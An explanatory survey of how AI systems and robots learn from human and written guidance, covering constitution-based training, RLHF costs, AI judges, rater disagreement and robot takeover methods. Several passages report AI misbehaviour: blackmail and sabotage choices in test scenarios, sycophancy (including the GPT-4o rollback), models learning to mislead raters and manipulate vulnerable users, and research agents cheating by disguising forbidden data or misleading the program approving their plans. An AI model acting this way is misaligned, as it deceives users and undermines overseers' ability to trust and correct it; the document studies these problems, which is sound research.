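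*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that the stages have to fit together. The researchers inserted short first-person comments, written to follow a constitution, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. A model with 3 billion parameters that saw these comments throughout pretraining chose the harmful option in unfamiliar moral dilemmas about 19 percentage points less often than one that saw them only at the end. But this advantage appeared only when fine-tuning used answers in the same style as the comments. In a smaller model, the advantage was about 4 points. Adding the comments only at the end of pretraining worked at least as well for resisting attempts to trick a model into harmful answers. The researchers measured choices in the dilemmas by the probabilities that the models gave to each option, so the results may not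 carry over to what larger models do when they act freely.

Google DeepMind's experience falls between those of the other two laboratories. Fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on conversations that showed desirable traits improved its results on all four alignment tests. Midtraining helped on most of them, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's other abilities. Early versions of the model could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The document that worked best also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them.

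### Reinforcement learning with written criteria

Anthropic still uses reinforcement learning after training Claude on the documents and examples. To test whether the effect of this earlier training lasts, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on documents about the constitution. They then used reinforcement learning to reduce harmful behaviour in all four, and the three versions trained on the documents kept their advantage. The researchers also made ordinary chat tasks more varied by adding tool descriptions and a wider range of instructions. This made scores on the blackmail and sabotage scenarios improve faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

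Written principles can also supply the reward at this stage. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe an OpenAI experiment with 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model generated realistic conversations to test each trait, with specific criteria for a good answer. In one, a user asks about a medical study that the assistant cited earlier but nobody can find. A good answer must withdraw the claim without inventing another source.

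These conversations made up 5% of the training data. The resulting model outperformed one given the same amount of ordinary training. It scored higher on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It was significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten tests they checked, so the improvement came from the written criteria rather than the subjects of the conversations.

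In another version, all the special conversations were about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating rose from 14% to 40% on impossible programming problems, which a model can pass only by cheating. OpenAI's two studies together suggest that its models generalised better from rewards for good behaviour than from stories about it, but the studies used different models and tests.

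### Constructed tests and machine-written data

Most of this evidence comes from situations researchers invented. Claude Sonnet 4 finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it couldn't have learned the scenario from that publication. But a model may still detect that a situation looks like a test. OpenAI warns that training on documents about alignment could make models better at recognising tests rather than better behaved. Claude Opus 4.5 never took the harmful action in Anthropic's tests of this kind, but Kutasov and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee safety in other situations.

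Models also write most of the training data, and often judge it. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), which adapts Anthropic's recipe, uses Claude Opus 5 to generate, rewrite and score about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution. If a model misunderstands a principle, it may write the mistake into the examples and then approve them. As a precaution against this, Anthropic's researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write the advice data, because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more likely to misbehave in the scenarios they were trying to fix. People can catch such problems only by checking the data or the trained model's behaviour, and conflicting principles make mistakes harder to recognise.

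Good documents and examples don't make up for bad rewards. If a programming task gives full marks to a model that tampers with the tests, reinforcement learning will encourage tampering. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would reduce that risk, and say that developers still need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

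## How much human time each method needs

A person who supervises a robot in training, ready to take over, must be there for every hour of practice. A reward model can score any number of outputs once people have made the comparisons that train it. Similarly, once people have written a constitution, a model can apply it to millions of answers.

### A simple cost formula

The human time that a method needs is roughly

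$$H = H_0 + fE + nt$$

$H_0$ is the time people spend preparing, for example by writing rules. $E$ is the hours the learner spends acting during training, and $f$ is the share of those hours that a person has to attend. $n$ is the number of judgements people give separately, such as comparisons, and $t$ is the time each one takes.

Suppose a learner needs 1,000 hours of practice. If a person watches all of it, $f$ is 1 and the person spends 1,000 hours. If people instead make 5,000 comparisons at four seconds each, they spend about 5.6 hours. Writing a rule might take two hours. If the learner needs 2,000 hours of practice instead, the time spent watching doubles, the time spent writing the rule stays the same, and the time spent on comparisons rises a little, for reasons explained below.

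When a learner needs only two hours of practice, watching it takes less human time than 5.6 hours of comparisons. This helps explain why takeover is popular with physical robots, which learned most of their tasks in one to two and a half hours with HIL-SERL. Having one person supervise several robots or letting a robot ask for help can also reduce $f$.

### RLHF in 2017

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model on human comparisons so that people would not have to judge everything their deep networks did. The networks needed so much experience that using a person's feedback directly as the reward would have taken far too much human time.

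In each comparison, a person watched two clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer on average, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The robot tasks used 700 comparisons each, and the agents performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The Atari games used 5,500 each, with mixed results. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on human feedback beat a standard algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. Each result with real human feedback comes from a single run.

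The Atari agents trained for 50 million steps. At 15 steps a second, that is about 926 hours of play, which the computer got through in about a day. The comparisons covered two clips of 25 steps each, or 275,000 steps in total, so people judged about 0.55% of what the agent did. This fits the paper's own figure of less than 1%. (The abstract that Christiano and colleagues published in the conference proceedings says about 0.1%, which is lower than the Atari numbers imply.)

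The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. For an Atari game, they estimated that computing cost $25 and five hours of labour at the US minimum wage cost $36. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would gain little.

That conclusion doesn't apply to language models. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, used more than 1.4 million human comparisons. If each one took 30 seconds, which is probably optimistic for two long answers, that would be about 11,700 hours.

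### Why a reward model needs fresh comparisons

A reward model learns only from the behaviour that people have compared. As the policy improves, it starts doing things that weren't in those comparisons, and the reward model may rate them inaccurately. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents in Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

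The researchers therefore spread the comparisons over the whole of training. For each Atari game, they collected 500 before training began, and then asked for new ones at a falling rate. After $T$ frames of training, the rate was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

so after five million frames people were answering half as often as at the start. The reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would have enough influence. With this schedule, doubling a run from 50 to 100 million frames would take only about a quarter more comparisons. $n$ does grow with experience, but much more slowly than the hours someone would spend watching.

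Classifiers that block dangerous actions also need fresh examples, but these can be much slower to collect, as the 111-day estimate for Pong showed.

### Skill, time and reuse

The table compares the skill each method requires, the time each input takes and how widely the learner can reuse it. The times for comparisons come from Christiano and colleagues, and the other times come from experiments described in earlier sections. Empty cells mean that none of these studies gives a comparable figure.

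| Method | Skill the person needs | Time per input | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Telling which of two outputs is better | 3–5 seconds for clips of 1–2 seconds | Any number of outputs, as long as they resemble the ones people compared |
| Demonstrations | Doing the task, if necessary by remote control | | Every later round of training, but mainly for situations like those shown |
| DAgger labels | Knowing the right action without being in control | 0.2 seconds in the kart game | The same as demonstrations, but also covers the learner's own mistakes |
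| Takeovers | Seeing trouble coming and steering out of it | | The recorded actions are reusable, but the time spent watching is not |
| Live approval | Judging progress from moment to moment | About 1 second per press in Bowling | Through a model of the person's signals, though people's standards change |
| Blocking | Recognising a dangerous action before it happens | 0.8 seconds per observation in Pong | Through a classifier, which can miss new dangers |
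| Verbal corrections and edits | Saying or showing what was wrong | | Often only for the same user or kind of request |
| Symbolic rules | Stating exact conditions and consequences | | Every situation that meets the condition |
| Written principles | Explaining good behaviour and checking how a model applies it | | Every answer that a model can rewrite or grade |

The time each input takes is a poor guide to which method needs the least human time overall, because the inputs carry different amounts of information. A steering label for the kart takes far less time than a comparison, but it covers only one moment.

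More skilled workers also cost more per hour. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, discussed below, paid online workers £9 an hour to label hate speech. Hiring an oncologist to check medical answers can cost $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026), and some of these tasks take several hours.

### Better interfaces for comparisons

One way to save time is to choose more useful pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

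In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave people more control. Their program sorts clips of a simulated robot into groups of similar movements and displays the groups as a ring. A person picks two groups, moves any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. If the person prefers a group of five clips to a group of three, the program turns that choice into five pairs that use every clip at least once. It could make 15 pairs, but when the researchers used every possible pair, the policies often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

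Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning trained a one-legged robot to hop forward, spending 21 minutes with this interface and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs. The robots trained with the new interface scored an average of 1,043 on the task's true reward, 60.9% higher than the 648 scored by those trained with pairs. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a press release from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, reports this as a 60% improvement to RLHF. The figure measures how well the robots hopped, not how much time people saved. With so few participants, the difference was not statistically significant, although the new interface produced the better robot in seven of the ten cases.

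Participants supplied 86.7% more preferences in the same 21 minutes, which is the more direct measure of time, and their error rate was slightly lower (10.8% against 12.8%). But the program derived these pairs from group choices. Five pairs from one choice are less informative than five separate decisions, because one mistake about the group can affect all five.

The paper also reports a statistically significant improvement of 69% across six simulated tasks, but programs replaced the human raters. The program that simulated a person exploring the clips used the clips' true rewards to choose its groups, and real users don't know those rewards. When every method received the same number of preferences, the remaining advantage over ordinary pairs was no longer statistically significant.

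Participants found the new interface more useful but said it took more effort. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 clips at a time and doubt that the design would suit language models. People can see at a glance that a robot has fallen over, but they have to read an essay to judge it.

### Automated takeover

For robots, the largest savings come from programs that do some of the operator's work. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, added such a program to HIL-SERL. It estimates the robot's progress $V_t$, from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at the end, and calculates

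$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma^i\,\big[\epsilon - (V_{t-i} - V_{t-i-1})\big]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the progress expected at each step, $K$ is the number of recent steps it considers, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives older steps less weight. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.02, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the robot has made no progress for three steps. The sum is 0.02 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 0.054. If the robot is 40% of the way through the task, $R_t$ is about 0.033. If it is 90% of the way through, $R_t$ is only about 0.005, so a pause just before the end is less likely to trigger a takeover.

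A network learns to predict this quantity. When the prediction is high enough, the program searches its records of past takeovers for a similar situation and finds a good position that the robot reached afterwards. A second policy, trained by behaviour cloning, then steers the robot towards that position.

| | HIL-SERL | UniIntervene |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on five tasks | 81% | 88% |
| Share of training steps under human control | 34.3% | 14.6% |

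The paper describes these results in relative terms, as 57% fewer human interventions and 8.6% higher success. Success rose by seven percentage points, or seven more successes in 100 test attempts, which could partly be luck. The reduction in human control is more convincing because it was large on every task.

The successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026), learns during training which of three controllers to use: the robot's own policy, a controller that steers the robot back towards a successful demonstration, or a program that plans a sequence of movements from the positions of the objects. It also occasionally lets the policy act without help to check whether the policy has improved. On one task, moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

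| | HIL-SERL | UniIntervene | UniIntervene++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success on five tasks | 83.67% | 83.67% | 89.67% |
| Share of training steps under human control | 54.03% | 18.84% | 0.77% |

At 0.77%, a person controls the robot for about 28 seconds in an hour of training, compared with 32 minutes for HIL-SERL. The original UniIntervene only matched HIL-SERL's success rate in this test, so the evidence that it saves human time is stronger than the evidence that it trains better robots.

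The robot still got help in 56% of training steps under UniIntervene++, almost all of it from the automatic controllers. When Lin and colleagues removed the planning program, success fell to zero on both tasks where they tried this. The share of human control doesn't include the time needed to set that program up, just as the first UniIntervene's figure leaves out the earlier takeovers that filled its records. Some of the work has moved into the formula's $H_0$ term. Someone also has to be ready to step in if the robot does something dangerous, so an hour of training may still occupy a person for an hour.

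### AI judges in place of people

An AI judge reduces the human part of $nt$ by making the comparisons itself, as one did for harmful answers in Constitutional AI.

Using a model instead of people to label data can save a lot of money. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labeling 3,800 TikTok comments as hate speech or not cost $316 with people (about 8.3 cents each) and $4.10 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (about a tenth of a cent each). Comparing two long answers would cost more with either people or a model.

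Whether AI labels are good enough depends heavily on the task. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six people and an AI judge check whether chatbot answers broke specific rules. The AI judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. But each question was narrow, and the test used only 90 answers.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Their test takes three people's labels for each item and replaces one of them with the model's. It measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. If $R_h$ is the agreement among people and $R_m$ is the agreement after the replacement, the model passes if the data show with enough confidence that

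$$R_m + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > R_h$$

For example, agreement among people who rated summaries was 0.60. This gives an allowance of 0.04, so agreement with the model included must stay above 0.56. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the replacement, agreement rose to 0.65.

Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35.3%). With the best prompt for each pairing, this rose to 47.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with its best prompts, but no model passed on the loneliness dataset, where people agreed most (0.90).

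Passing the test means less when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Most of the datasets about preferences between AI outputs fell below that level. About 100 items are often enough for the test, so a developer could check a judge with around 300 human labels, three per item, before relying on it for many thousands more.

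An AI judge can also have consistent biases, which are particularly harmful in RLHF because training rewards the policy for exploiting them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers formatted with headings, bullet points and bold text with answers in plain prose. Two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. A policy trained on their choices would probably learn to add bullet points whether or not readers wanted them.

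Adding more AI judges may not help if they share the same biases. *LLMAdBench* (2026) studies people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. A majority vote of eight AI judges predicted those preferences less well than one 8-billion-parameter model trained on human choices, so the human choices evidently contained information that the judges lacked.

One compromise saves human time by using people only where they add most. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a limited amount of human labeling on selected comparisons and leaves the rest to an AI. It also describes an earlier method, hybrid preference routing, which predicts the quality of the reward model that each mixture of human and AI labels would produce and picks the best mixture. Experiments on that method tested reward models and how well they chose the best of several answers, but not policies trained on the mixture.

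### Automated alignment researchers

AI can also take over some of the work of deciding how to train a model. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a 2026 experiment at Anthropic in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes and used the score to plan the next attempt.

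The score is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closes:

$$\frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

If a model scores 0.40 before training and 0.91 afterwards, the method has closed 85% of the gap.

That was also the agents' average result on deception, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, while methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers closed 20% on average. The comparison was uneven because the people had up to eight hours to devise a method but couldn't test and revise it, while the agents could submit more than 150 attempts. Taking the best of that many noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. The agents' best method on deception did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for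 people to refine.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. The total costs are closer. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the computing for training, while one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

In a harder test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the agent was optimizing for the same automated audit that produced these figures. The early version had also received some training relevant to alignment, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

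Another Claude model looked for cheating in the records of the main experiments and found attempts in 39 of 1,601, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had run the same method again, hoping to get a better score by luck. Others disguised forbidden training data or tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. None of these attempts produced a method that the researchers reported as a success, but the model checking the records could have missed some.

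People still chose what to measure, reading about 25 questions and 25 model answers for each candidate benchmark before deciding whether to use it. They also set up the checks, which had limits. The best methods lowered the models' instruction-following scores on all ten problems, by up to 12 percentage points, but the samples were too small for the automatic check to count this as a real decline.

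## Inconsistent and mistaken human guidance

Human guidance helps only if it is right. People disagree with each other, the same person gives different answers at different times, and sometimes nearly everyone agrees on a wrong judgement. Collecting more data helps with only some of these faults.

### What more data can fix

Suppose $m$ people each score the same answer $k$ times, and the learner uses the average. The expected squared difference between that average and the score the answer deserves is

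$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{mk}$$

Here $b$ is the mistake that everyone shares, $\sigma_p$ measures how much people's usual scores differ, and $\sigma_t$ measures how much one person's scores vary between occasions. If $b$ is 1 and the other two are 2, a single score has an expected squared error of 9. Averaging 100 scores from the same person reduces it to about 5, and averaging one score from each of 100 people reduces it to about 1.1. More scores can't reduce it below 1, because the shared mistake remains.

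The formula treats disagreement as error, but people sometimes disagree because they want different things. If half of a chatbot's users want short answers and half want long ones, more ratings measure the split more precisely but don't settle which answer to give. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 2025, points out that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. The formula also assumes that a person's scores vary at random. If their standards drift in one direction, old judgements go out of date and only new ones help.

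### How often raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group, who supplied no training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. People choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. If all comparisons were equally hard, a 72.6% agreement rate would mean each contractor picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time, since $0.84^2 + 0.16^2$ is about 0.73.

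Later studies found similar rates. *HREF* (2024) collected four judgements of each pair of answers from university graduates, whose average agreement was 67.0%. In *RMB* (2024), students agreed 70% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 86% of the time about which was more harmless, so agreement depends on what raters are asked to judge as well as on the raters themselves.

A reward model inherits the disagreements in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices and 72.4% of the choices made by the groups they were trained on. They matched the new group's choices nearly as often as two contractors agreed with each other. But the contractors hadn't written most of the prompts and had to guess what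 the customers wanted, so their agreement doesn't show that they guessed correctly.

People are also inconsistent in their own judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Judgements that one answer was only slightly better were so unreliable that the researchers left them out of their later tests. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared each person's scores on pairs of similar prompts. In one dataset, the typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs. Some of these differences may have been justified, because the prompts weren't identical.

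Changes over time can be systematic too. People training a virtual dog, for example, judged the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved before. To check whether raters' standards were drifting, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between the same model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. Raters preferred the model's summaries at a roughly constant rate, which gave no sign of drift.

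### Exploiting the reward model's errors

Even with perfect raters, a reward model would make mistakes, because it learns from a limited number of their choices. Training then favours answers whose scores are too high. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's real quality plus an independent random error, and both have a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of 64 answers will score about 3.3 points above average, but only half of that lead will come from quality and the rest from error, because selecting by score favours both equally.

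Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect in reinforcement learning. They trained several summarisers against one reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties for departing from the starting model. People liked the summaries better at first. With further training, the reward model predicted more improvement while people's opinion of the summaries fell, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with their preferences. A stronger KL penalty and new human comparisons both limit this problem, which is called reward-model over-optimisation.

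Even a reward model that predicted raters' judgments perfectly would reproduce their mistakes, and the policy would learn to exploit them.

### Learning to win approval

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI study, trained summarisers that mostly copied sentences from the original text. Raters liked the results, but the researchers suspected the raters were relying on simple rules of thumb. They called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who had trained it, because such an evaluation can't reveal mistakes the raters share.

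Human raters sometimes make the mistake of rewarding flattery. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that RLHF made models more likely to repeat users' opinions back to them. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a truthful one, and that reward models trained on the raters' choices sometimes scored such answers higher too.

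Two experiments in 2024 tested the effects of rewarding models for approval from people who are mistaken or easily influenced. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to check either models' answers to questions about long passages or computer programs the models had written. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

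Williams and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Such behaviour would probably not show up in average ratings. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation but not how often it does so in practice.

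### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for correctness, safety, whether users like the answers, and other qualities. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal,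 which had been limiting flattery.

In an invented example, the main reward signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the ratings are added with a weight of 0.5, the honest answer scores higher, by 1.15 to 1.05. If the weight is raised to 1 and both signals stay the same, training favours the flattering answer, by 1.5 to 1.3.

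OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI launched the update because users seemed to like it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and how much people used the model, so it relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward. This was much like the problem the 2019 study had warned about. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

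OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results from removing each change separately. The thumbs data probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

### Takeovers by struggling operators

When a person takes control of a robot, their mistakes can go straight into its training data. This is a particular problem for humanoid robots, which are hard to operate. In *ROVE*, a June 2026 study led by XPENG Robotics, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot's body and hands with their own movements. The operator can't feel what the robot touches and has to match its pose in the middle of a failing attempt. Even skilled operators often hesitate or pull the hands back before fixing the problem.

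HG-DAgger trains a robot to copy everything the operator does during a takeover. After this training, the robot was worse at erasing a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster than after training on demonstrations alone, and it often hesitated as the operators had.

ROVE estimates which actions led to progress. Its value function resembles RECAP's, with a reward of −1 for each step and −500 for failing. ROVE also subtracts 500 when the operator finishes adjusting and starts making progress. The robot's failing actions and the operator's hesitation therefore get low values, but the recovery afterwards doesn't.

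The value function also gives more weight to the better outcomes in its data. Suppose half the attempts from the same situation end with a total of −100 and half with −500. An ordinary estimate would be the average, −300. ROVE multiplies the squared error by $\tau$ when the outcome is better than predicted and by $1-\tau$ when it is worse. With $\tau = 0.9$, the estimate is −140, closer to what a good recovery achieves. The policy then trains on labelled actions as in RECAP, except that human corrections get the positive label only if they score in the top 30% of actions.

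Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, success rose from 45% to 80% at the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at the toaster. Each round also added data, so the gains can't all be attributed to the method. A smaller test changed only the timing of the penalty. When the researchers moved it to the start of the takeover, so that the hesitation counted as part of the recovery, success at the whiteboard fell from 65% to 50%. With 20 attempts each, that is 13 successes against 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

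### Takeovers as preferences

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, published in May, assume less about the operator. They take an intervention to mean that the person's action was better than the robot's, but not that it was the best one available. The policy learns mainly from reinforcement learning on task success. Wherever someone has taken over, training also reduces

$$g(s)\,\big(\lVert a - a^+\rVert - \lVert a - a^-\rVert\big)$$

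where $a$ is the policy's current action, $a^+$ is the person's action and $a^-$ is the robot action that it replaced. Each pair of double bars measures the distance between two actions, so the policy moves towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

The gate $g(s)$ sets how much this matters in situation $s$. If the critic rates the person's action and the policy's current action equally, training moves the gate towards 0.5. If it rates the person's action 0.5 points higher, the target is about 0.62, and if 0.5 points lower, about 0.38. Where nobody has taken over, training pushes the gate towards zero. The person's influence therefore shrinks as the robot improves.

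The table shows how often a real robot arm succeeded without help after training:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

OHP-RL had a clear lead only with the ball. A more informative test used deliberately crude takeovers, in which the operator moved the robot away from danger but not towards a good position for the task. On the sandbag task, success fell from 66% to 30% with SiLRI, which partly imitates the operator, and from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL. Treating takeovers as preferences, as OHP-RL does, reduced the harm from imprecise guidance but didn't eliminate it.

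### Conflicting principles

Written principles apply the same words to every answer, but the words can conflict or mean different things to different readers. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". Three language models wrote requests that forced a choice between the values in each pair, along with versions in which the user clearly favoured one of them. In one example, a user wants a paragraph telling the company's board that moving to cloud computing will definitely save 50%, with no caveats.

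Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores. If half the models scored 1 and half scored 4, the standard deviation would be 1.5, the researchers' threshold for high disagreement. Of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced it across most of the models.

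These figures are weak evidence about everyday use, because the researchers designed the requests to cause conflict. Models from different companies also follow different documents, so they can disagree even if no document is faulty. A better test used only five OpenAI models and OpenAI's own Model Spec. Judges found that all five broke the specification, or might have, in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and 5.1% of those where the five disagreed strongly.

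Three language models served as judges, and each pair agreed only 68% to 77% of the time. One user asked for a school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because it contained no false statements, while another objected that leaving out established theories was itself inaccurate. Both readings seem reasonable, so the disagreement points to a gap in the specification.

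Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, examined the text of the Model Spec directly, which can find conflicts that every model resolves the same way. They extracted 405 rules and had a language model look for situations in which a model couldn't follow two rules of equal authority. It reported 13, and the researchers confirmed five. For example, under one rule the model should change only what the user asked it to change, and under another its code should run. If a user asks the model to add comments to a program that contains a syntax error, and wants only code in reply, the model has to break one of the two rules.

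Models can also interpret a single principle differently. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), different models that considered a principle relevant agreed 72.2% of the time about which answer it favoured. Repeated runs of the same model agreed 80.5% of the time. Like human raters, AI judges therefore differ both from one another and from their own earlier judgments. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that three leading models given more detailed definitions still disagreed about cases such as role-play aimed at real people.

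### What direct guidance can and can't avoid

A policy that trains directly on human input has no separate reward model whose errors it could exploit, which is an advantage over RLHF. But the person's own errors remain, as the hesitant humanoid trained with HG-DAgger showed. A chatbot that learns from users' follow-up messages could learn flattery as easily as it could from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Direct guidance can also make one person's mistakes matter more, because a reward model trained on many raters averages out some of their differences, while a robot with one trainer learns from all of that trainer's habits.

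Many direct methods also rely on learned estimates other than a reward model. HIL-SERL, ROVE and OHP-RL all train a network to predict future reward, and its errors can distort the policy's training much as a reward model's errors can. Rewarding robots for visible success partly protects against this, as checkable answers do for language models, but the protection comes from the task rather than the type of human input.

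### Several raters

Having several people judge each comparison reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority choice of three raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. If each rater were independently right 72% of the time, the majority would be right about 81% of the time. The smaller improvement may mean that the raters shared some mistakes, although the researchers were also inconsistent. Using three raters triples the cost of each comparison and doesn't correct mistakes that all three make.

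Asking more careful questions can also reduce inconsistency. In *DMoERM* (2024), three people ranked pairs of texts, either directly or after scoring them on five aspects such as readability and logic. Agreement about which text was better overall was higher when the aspects were scored first. This shows that the choices were more consistent, but not necessarily that they were better.

### Stated reasons

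Giving the reason for a correct choice can stop a reward model from learning the wrong preference from it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to pick up a box big enough for some toys. If the big box is red in every comparison, the reward model may learn to prefer red boxes. The person can prevent this by adding "because the box is larger".

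Their method represents both the robot's behaviour and the reason as lists of numbers, $\phi$ and $\psi$, and calculates the part of the behaviour that lies in the direction of the reason:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi$$

Suppose the first number stands for size and the second for redness. If the behaviour is (3, 4) and the reason is (1, 0), the part of the behaviour along the reason is (3, 0), which contains only the size. Training makes this part explain the person's choice. In the stricter of two versions, the rest of the behaviour must earn the same reward for both options, so redness can't account for the choice.

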